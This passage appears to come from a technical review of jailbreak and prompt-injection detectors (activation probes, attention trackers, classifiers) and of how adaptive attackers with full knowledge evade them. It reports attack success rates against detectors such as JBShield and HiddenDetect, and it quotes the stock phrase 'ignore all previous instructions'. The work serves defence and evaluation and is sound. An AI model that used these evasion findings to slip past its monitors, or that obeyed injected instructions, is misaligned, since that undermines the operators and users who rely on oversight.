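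Google has since put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, with these findings informing the design.

### What recent system cards report

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation classifiers monitor the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they generate text. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides. This is useful for chat because a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a refusal.

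The published figures are hard to convert into detection rates. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on its largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. "Potentially harmful" can include legitimate work, so this doesn't mean detection is ten times better. Users can retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the later Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the largest GPT-5.6 model. The 91.5% figure reflects the model's training, not its classifiers. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity.

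Anthropic similarly chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cyber capabilities. The model's classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The 0.05% refusal rate from Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how often users of a more capable model will encounter refusals.

### Five signals tested on the same injections

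The company studies measure how well a probe finds harmful requests. Prompt injection also requires a choice between finding the attack and finding out whether it worked. Gupta and Tembey tested five signals on both questions, with 2,000 injections for each of two models and the same 1,000 harmless prompts as controls. All the prompts had the same layout, with a trusted task followed by external content. The signals were:

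- **Attention Tracker**, which measures how much attention selected heads give to the trusted task. Its usual procedure chose 19 heads in Qwen3.6 and 12 in Gemma 4.
- **PIShield**, a linear probe on the activations of the prompt's last token, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- **The exposure probe** of Dong and colleagues, also a linear probe on the last token before the response. Its training data came from agents at work, with labels for whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
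- **Role Confusion**, which uses a probe trained to tell system, user, assistant and tool text apart. The score is how much the external content resembles a system message inside the model.
- **J-Lens**, which translates activations into words that the model may be about to use. A classifier then looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud".

The table gives AUROCs for each group of attacks against the controls.

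| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The first three signals rank successful attacks higher on both models, and the last two rank them lower. A single AUROC would not show this difference. Over all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 and PIShield 0.793, although the groups of attacks they detect well are almost opposite.

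Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections are the easiest to recognize. An order to ignore all previous instructions gives PIShield a strong signal, but the model also rejects it easily. A subtler instruction gives a weaker signal and has a better chance of working. Attention Tracker and Role Confusion measure something closer to the injection's influence, which is whether the model draws on the external text and whether it treats that text as having authority. Earlier results from the Role Confusion team support the second measure. When the team grouped injections by how closely they resembled the user's own text inside the model, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

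This explanation doesn't account for the exposure probe. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe on the activations just before the response, trained on labels for whether an injection is present, not whether it succeeds. Yet it ranks successful attacks higher. The two probes use different layers (18 and 24 on Qwen) and very different training data, and either difference could be the reason. So the kind of signal doesn't by itself determine what a detector finds, and builders should test their detector on successful and failed attacks separately.

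#### Blocking and logging

Blocking makes most sense for attacks that would succeed. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, Attention Tracker, with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen, would catch about half of the successful attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. PIShield, with an AUROC of 0.637, would catch about 3%. On Gemma, Attention Tracker would catch about 27% and PIShield about 15%.

Failed injections are still worth logging, because they show that someone has planted instructions in a document. By the same calculation, PIShield would catch about 72% of the failed attacks on Gemma, while Attention Tracker would catch only 3%.

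An operator could use both the PIShield and Attention Tracker scores. If only PIShield raises an alarm, the system can let the answer through and quarantine the document for review. If both raise an alarm, it should block the answer. If only Attention Tracker raises one, the document may contain a subtle attack or an instruction that the user asked the model to follow, so the system should use a slower check to decide whether to block the answer. Gupta and Tembey evaluated scores, not a policy like this one, and someone would have to measure how often each combination occurs in harmless traffic.

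The signals also differ in when they are available. J-Lens, as tested, uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't prevent the model from starting to answer. The other four are available before the model generates its first word.

### Comparing layers and attention in jailbreaks

Jailbreak signals can be read at different points in a model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis compared the attention output at each layer of eight models with the output of the whole layer, which also includes the feed-forward part. Both are hidden activations, not attention weights. One of the models, Mamba2, has no attention, so they used its nearest equivalent.

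They arranged each layer's activations in a three-dimensional table of prompts, tokens and activation values. They then used tensor decomposition to summarize each prompt in 20 numbers, which they gave to a small classifier. Both readings separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well, starting in the early layers.

This suggests that a detector doesn't need the full layer output. But the classifier succeeds so early in the network that it may mostly be picking up wording. The jailbreaks were largely role-play and explicit instructions to abandon safety rules, which are easy to recognize from the text. The test didn't include optimized attacks such as GCG.

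Kadali and Papalexakis also tried to stop jailbreaks by skipping layers in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. For each prompt, they skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless answers. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers stopped 61 and disrupted 8. They conclude that whole layers contain more of the computation behind a jailbreak.

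The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Skipping a whole layer also removes its attention part, which damages the model more, and the experiment counted incoherent text as a successful defense. The system also disrupts the model mainly on prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, so a good detector combined with any sufficiently disruptive change could produce similar numbers. Skipping randomly chosen layers on the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

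### Access, timing and cost

Many operators will find that access to the model settles the choice before accuracy does.

| Detector | What it needs | Earliest result | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | parameters and gradients | before the response | one forward and one backward pass |
| Attention Tracker | attention weights | before the response | storing the weights |
| Activation probe | hidden activations | before or during the response | almost none |
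| CausalArmor | token probabilities from a second model | when the agent proposes an action | n + 2 contexts for n tool results |
| CRV | activations, gradients and transcoders | after each reasoning step | training the transcoders, then one graph per step |
| Output filter | text | during the response | a second model that reads the text |

A company that uses a closed model through an API can normally use only methods that work on text or on a second model. When the main model changes, a probe or attention classifier normally needs retraining, but an output filter may only need retesting because it still reads the same kind of text.

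Storing attention maps takes extra time as well as memory. Gupta and Tembey had to switch to slower attention code for Attention Tracker but could keep the fast version for the activation probes. At 2,048 tokens, peak memory was 9.6 GB with stored attention maps, compared with 2.2 GB for a classifier on hidden activations. The maps grow with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt ten times as long would need about 100 times as much memory for them.

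Attention Tracker also has fewer layers to choose from in some newer models. Qwen3.6, for example, has full attention maps in only every fourth layer, or 10 of its 40 layers.

LEMON, which turns attention into a graph so that it can transfer to new models, adds 6–8% to generation time. This is small compared with what a removal test adds, but far more than a linear probe adds. The overhead may not matter for short answers or for operators with spare capacity. Gradient methods are harder to fit into a chat service because text-generation software usually isn't set up to run backward passes.

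### When does combining detectors help?

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their Haiku filter were less correlated than those of two text filters. A weighted average of the probe and Haiku filter scores missed fewer attacks than either detector alone or the two text filters combined. They chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku filter.

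Combining signals doesn't always help. Snyder and colleagues gained nothing by combining their four signals for detecting factual hallucinations, perhaps because all four came from the same point in the same computation.

For prompt injection, Attention Tracker and PIShield look like a promising pair because each detects attacks that the other ranks poorly. Qin and colleagues' BASIS already combines predictions of whether an injection is present and whether it will succeed, though it derives both from attention. It is still unclear whether adding attention signals would improve a system that already has a good probe and filter.

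In a cascade, the second detector checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first one misses. If a probe flags 95% of attacks and a filter confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Raising an alarm when either detector fires would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. Builders usually keep the cascade, set the first threshold low and accept many unnecessary second checks. Attacks that score very low on the probe will still get through, however good the filter is.

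### A chat service

A chat service should probably use an activation probe on all traffic and an exchange classifier on what the probe flags. The classifier is essential because nearly all the traffic is harmless. Attention scores are harder to use here because there is often no trusted instruction to compare with the user's message.

The probe should keep running while the model writes, because some jailbreaks become obvious only in the answer. Pausing the text during the second check, as OpenAI does, seems better than refusing immediately. The tests should also include long conversations, since a probe that averages over all tokens can fail almost completely on them.

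GradSafe is an option for a small operator with an open model and very few labeled examples. With more examples, a probe is usually better. At a 1% false-positive rate, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe caught more attacks than GradSafe on three of four models, and the probe doesn't need a backward pass.

An operator without access to activations can run a small exchange classifier first, then a larger one on the exchanges it flags. In Anthropic's tests, this used about eight times as much compute as the version with a probe, but much less than running a large classifier on every exchange.

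### An agent that reads email

An output filter for harmful text offers an email agent little protection, because a request to pay an invoice contains no harmful text, even if an attacker wrote the invoice. The most important check is whether the user permitted the action, and it should happen just before the agent sends, pays or deletes something. The agent should compare the proposed action with the user's request and, if permission is still unclear, ask the user.

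A removal test such as CausalArmor can support this check by showing which email the action depends on. Strong influence doesn't prove an attack, so the system should use the result only to decide what to sanitize or show to the user.

A presence probe can score every email and tool result for the log with little compute. An attention classifier trained to predict attack success could help decide when to interrupt the agent. But the classifier would need training data from the agent's own tools, since attention detectors trained on other data did poorly on AgentDojo's tool results.

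If there is time to build only one of these, it should be the permission check, because it can stop a wrong payment even when every detector has missed the email that caused it.

### Question answering over documents

Here the most common failure is probably an answer that the documents don't support. The system has both the documents and the answer, so the natural final check is to have a language model compare them claim by claim. A filter trained to detect dangerous content wouldn't flag a wrong date or phone number.

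Running that comparison on every answer may take too much compute, and attention is most useful in that case. The lookback ratio needs only each new token's attention to the earlier text, so the software can compute it during generation without storing the full attention maps. It can then send the most doubtful passages to the comparison model.

Whether to use attention or activations depends on how much the documents and questions vary, because Lookback Lens tended to beat activations only on unfamiliar tasks. An insurer that answers the same kinds of questions about one type of contract could label a few thousand answers and train an activation probe. A service that accepts any document should test both, but shouldn't expect either to work well enough to reject answers without a second check.

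Documents can also contain injections, so a presence probe is worth running on each new document when the operator adds it to the collection. The probe only has to run once per document, and someone can review an alarm before any answer to a user depends on that document.

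## Testing a detector against attackers who know it

Most of the results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Once a detector is in use, some attackers will study it, and its detection rate on published attacks is a poor guide to how well it will detect theirs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two broad evaluations of published defenses. In one, adaptive attackers got past all eight prompt-injection defenses tested, with success rates above 50%. In the other, success rates against twelve defenses were above 90%.

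### What the attacker knows

Attackers with no knowledge of the detector use published attacks or invent new ones without feedback from it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only this level. So did Gupta and Tembey, although they describe some of their attacks as adaptive. Their attackers changed the attacks according to whether the model had complied, but never saw a detector's score. "Adaptive" can therefore mean adapted to the model rather than to the detector.

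At the next level, attackers can submit a prompt, see the detector's score for it, and try again. Attackers with full knowledge have the model's parameters and the detector itself, including its reference set and threshold.

A hosted service usually doesn't show users the detector's score. They see only whether the service answered, and perhaps a pause while a second check runs. That still helps an attacker who can try thousands of prompts, but the operator can limit attempts and close accounts. With an open-weight model, attackers have full knowledge if the detector is public too. If the detector is private, attackers can probably build a close copy from the model and the published method. Researchers have developed most attribution-based detectors on open models, so it makes sense to test them against attackers with full knowledge.

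### Five detectors against full knowledge

Zhang and colleagues, who designed MTK, tested it and four other detectors against attackers with full knowledge of the detectors. Of the other four, GradSafe uses parameter gradients and the rest use hidden activations. HiddenDetect compares the activations with a refusal direction, HSF feeds last-layer activations to a small classifier, and SaP checks whether the activations stay inside a region it has learned to treat as safe.

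Each detector's threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated prompts, and the detector was then tested on 500 attacks aimed specifically at it. The table gives the true-positive rates for these attacks and, for comparison, for ordinary GCG attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks, Llama-2 | Targeted attacks, Llama-2 | Targeted attacks, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
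| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The four detectors that look for a fixed pattern caught nothing on Vicuna. On Llama-2, only HSF among them kept most of its detection rate, which was already low. MTK, which tracks a prompt's nearest neighbors through the layers, kept most of its detection rate on both models.

MTK also flagged an average of 85% of prompts in 27 further tests on Llama-2, the same rate as on Vicuna. These tests covered three versions of the attack at nine settings each. The average is somewhat inflated because it includes six tests in which the attack never got the model to comply and MTK flagged every prompt. Without those six, the average is 81%. The lowest rate was 29%, in a test where only 21% of the attacks worked.

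MTK may also have faced a weaker attack than the other detectors. Its score depends on rankings, which have no usable gradient, so the attackers had to use approximations. They could attack the other detectors using each detector's own calculation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may do better.

The threshold is a second problem. Zhang and colleagues set it on curated prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK catches far fewer ordinary attacks once the threshold is adjusted for real traffic. Neither team measured the targeted attacks at that stricter threshold, but MTK would probably catch fewer of those too.

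At the stricter threshold, MTK caught only 3.4% of the Zulu translations on Llama-2 and 10.8% of AutoDAN prompts on Mistral. An attacker who has read these results may be able to use one of these attacks as it is, without optimizing it against MTK. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that the other four detectors are fragile, but much weaker evidence that MTK is robust.

### Counting the attacks that succeed unseen

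An attack on a guarded model has to do two things: get a harmful answer and avoid an alarm. Zhang and colleagues combine the attack success rate (ASR) and the true-positive rate into one measure of evasive success:

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR)

For HiddenDetect on Llama-2, the attack success rate was 0.81 and the evasive success rate was 0.78. The true positive rate (TPR) was therefore about 0.04, since 1 − TPR = 0.78/0.81 ≈ 0.96.

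They describe the product as a joint probability, but it is one only if the detector is equally likely to flag attacks that succeed and attacks that fail. Suppose that 50 of 100 attacks succeed and the detector flags 50. The formula gives 25 unseen successes. If the detector flagged exactly the 50 successful attacks, the real number is 0. If it flagged exactly the 50 failures, the real number is 50. In general, the two rates only narrow the answer to a range:

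max(0, ASR − TPR) ≤ unseen successes ≤ min(ASR, 1 − TPR)

For MTK on Llama-2, with an ASR of 0.72 and a TPR of 0.76, evasive success could be anywhere from 0 to 24%, and the product is 17%. For GradSafe the range is 45% to 57%. These ranges don't overlap, so MTK's advantage in this comparison doesn't depend on the formula. However, Zhang and colleagues rely on the formula when they state that evasive success never exceeded 19% in the 27 tests. In one test the ASR was 0.38 and the TPR 0.52, so up to 38% of the attacks could have succeeded undetected.

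The product is most misleading when a detector's scores correlate with whether an injection succeeds. Attention Tracker tends to score successful injections higher than failed ones, so the product would overstate how many get through. For PIShield, which tends to score successful injections lower, it would understate the number.

The solution is to record, for every attack, both whether it succeeded and whether the detector caught it. Qin and colleagues do this for BASIS, which has separate attention classifiers for whether an injection is present and whether it succeeded. In their hardest test, 45 of 50 injections succeeded. BASIS blocked 33 of these and 2 of the 5 that failed, so 12 of the 50 (24%) succeeded without being blocked. Multiplying the success rate (90%) by the miss rate (30%) would have given 27%.

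### Does hiding from the detector spoil the attack?

Some signals may be hard to hide because the attack depends on them. An injection, for example, works only if the model uses the injected text. For this dependence to protect a detector, three things have to be true:

1. The attack can't succeed without the process that the detector is meant to measure.
2. The detector covers every route that this process can take through the model.
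3. The threshold is low enough that a weaker version of the process, still strong enough for the attack to work, would raise an alarm.

The first is very plausible for prompt injection. The second is doubtful for a detector such as Attention Tracker, which may use only three heads. The third depends on harmless traffic, because false alarms limit how low an operator can set the threshold.

A jailbreak's success can also lower a detector's score. HiddenDetect and GradSafe both seem to pick up signs that the model is about to refuse. A good jailbreak suppresses refusal, which should lower both scores. This may be part of the reason both detectors did so badly against targeted attacks.

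The best evidence that hiding from a detector weakens an attack comes from AlignSentinel, another attention-based detector. Jia and colleagues tested it on three models against attackers who optimized their injections with the detector in mind. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0% to between 5% and 8%, so at most 8% can have both escaped detection and succeeded. The attacks' success rate fell from 41–49% to 17–20%.

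Each search ran for only 50 steps and ended with attacks that worked less than half as often as the ones it started from, even though attack success was one of the objectives. A search that was too short or badly tuned would produce the same pattern, so these results may not reflect the clear trade-off that Jia and colleagues see in them.

BASIS had more mixed results. It blocked 47 of 50 successful injections from ordinary attacks. Qin and colleagues then tested two kinds of optimized attack against each of its two classifiers. BASIS blocked every successful injection in three of these four tests. In the fourth, it blocked 33 of 45 (73%), but with so few injections, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%.

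Attackers could sometimes, but not usually, hide the attention signal and keep the attack working. All four tests used the same model, task and instruction. They did not include equally strong attackers who ignored the detector, so it is unclear how much hiding the signal reduced the attacks' success.

The evidence against the argument is stronger for activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who got a model to produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless to several detectors. Those attackers could change the embeddings directly, which a user typing text can't do.

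A direct test for attention signals would give two groups of attackers the same injections, model and amount of compute. One group would aim only for success, while the other would know the attention detector and also try to evade it. The experiment would then be repeated with a probe that detects only the presence of an injection, set to the same initial detection rate as the attention detector. If the argument is right, evading the attention detector should reduce the attackers' success much more than evading the probe, and more compute should not eliminate this difference.

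Researchers could check the second premise separately by blocking attention to the injected text only in the detector's chosen heads. If the injections still worked, the model could follow them without attending to the injected text through those heads, and attackers might find a way to exploit this.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* points to properties that attackers can't easily change, such as where a text came from. An attacker can change the attention an email receives by rewording it, but the rewording doesn't change who sent it.

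### JBShield's failure and repair

JBShield computes two scores from hidden activations, one for toxic content and one for jailbreak technique. It raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even for attacks modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar reached success rates of up to 53.4% with better-targeted attacks.

That figure leaves out the 12 of 100 requests for which the search produced no finished attack. Over all 100, the rate is 47%. Recalibrating JBShield on 10 to 50 examples still left attack success rates between 44% and 64%. Requiring two high scores presumably reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses an attack whenever either score is low.

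Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction in three layers, at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these numbers, f, with those of harmless prompts and of plainly harmful ones, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the group's average and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, d is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmful ones average −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A prompt at 0 is 6 standard deviations from the first group and 4 from the second. RTV takes the smaller distance, 4, and flags the prompt if that distance exceeds the threshold. It therefore flags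 prompts that resemble neither group and leaves plainly harmful requests to the model's own refusal.

RTV flagged all 164 attacks that had been aimed at JBShield, at a threshold set for 5% false positives. This shows that RTV fixed the known failure, but Derya and Sunar had designed it after studying what such attacks looked like inside the model. They therefore also tested it against new attacks designed with full knowledge of RTV. At most 7 of 100 succeeded, and the search took 13 times as many steps as the search against JBShield.

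They explain this result with another version of the argument about success, suggesting that suppressing refusal conflicts with looking harmless. Their measurements only partly support this. In the earliest of the three layers, the successful attacks lay between the harmful and harmless prompts, so suppressing refusal seems to have moved them toward the harmless group. In the last layer, the attacks were closer to the harmful group again.

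The 7% may also be too low. Most searches used nearly all of their 600 steps, so it is unclear what more steps would achieve. The published attack formula also appears to contain a mistake that would push the search partly in the wrong direction. If the code has the same mistake, the test was much weaker than intended.

RTV still has trouble with some ordinary attacks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%. JBShield had the advantage of examples from each attack family, which RTV doesn't need. All of these tests used a single model.

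### How a small budget can make a detector look robust

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) presents a detector built from a small *state-space model*, a network that reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of them. The detector caught every harmful prompt in six styles, including direct requests and role-play.

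The first adaptive test allowed only tiny changes to the embeddings. Over 20 direct requests, the average score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, with an alarm threshold of 0. Detection stayed at 100%, but the attack had moved the average score less than 0.2% of the way to the threshold. When attackers could change the text itself, 28 of 30 direct requests escaped detection with access to the scores alone, and all 30 did with full access. Each attack took at most ten steps.

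None of the role-play prompts evaded the detector. Thapliyal suggests this is because longer prompts spread the harmful signal over many positions, which may well be true. But ten steps can change only a small part of a long prompt, so having too few steps could also explain the result.

The low threshold also made the detector look more robust. With the threshold at 0, the detector flagged 56% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Raising it to 2.46 reduced this to 1%, but the average direct request would then score only about 1.2 above the threshold instead of 3.7.

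In these tests, Thapliyal measured only how often the edited requests evaded the detector and did not check whether they would still have produced harmful answers, so the 100% is not a jailbreak success rate.

Thapliyal also offers a mathematical guarantee for a simpler classifier of toxic comments, but not for the jailbreak detector. For 59% of examples, no change of up to 0.0001 in each embedding value can alter the classifier's verdict. However, a one-letter typo typically changes the embedding by more than that.

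### What a credible test includes

A builder who claims that a detector is robust should be able to show:

- **Full knowledge.** The attackers have the model, the detector and its threshold, even if the operator plans to keep the detector secret. A hosted service can add a second test with only what its users see.
- **A strong attack.** The targeted attack works on the unprotected model and evades the detector more often than any published attack does. If an ordinary family gets through more easily, the test has not found the worst case.
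- **A growing budget.** The report gives the rate of unseen successes at several budgets, up to the point where more steps or attempts stop helping.
- **Different attackers.** At least one attack works without gradients, and people who did not build the detector also try to break it.
- **The whole system.** Attackers face all the detectors together. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that combining several did not stop adaptive attackers.
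- **Direct counts.** The builder records success and detection for every attempt, using a threshold set on real traffic, and includes the attempts that produced nothing.
- **A new attack after each repair.** Rerunning the old attacks shows only that the known failure is gone.

The number of attempts matters too. Seven unseen successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts with no unseen success. Even a low rate may not protect a service that allows retries. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of unseen success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice some requests are harder than others, so the test should also measure how often repeated attempts at the same request succeed.
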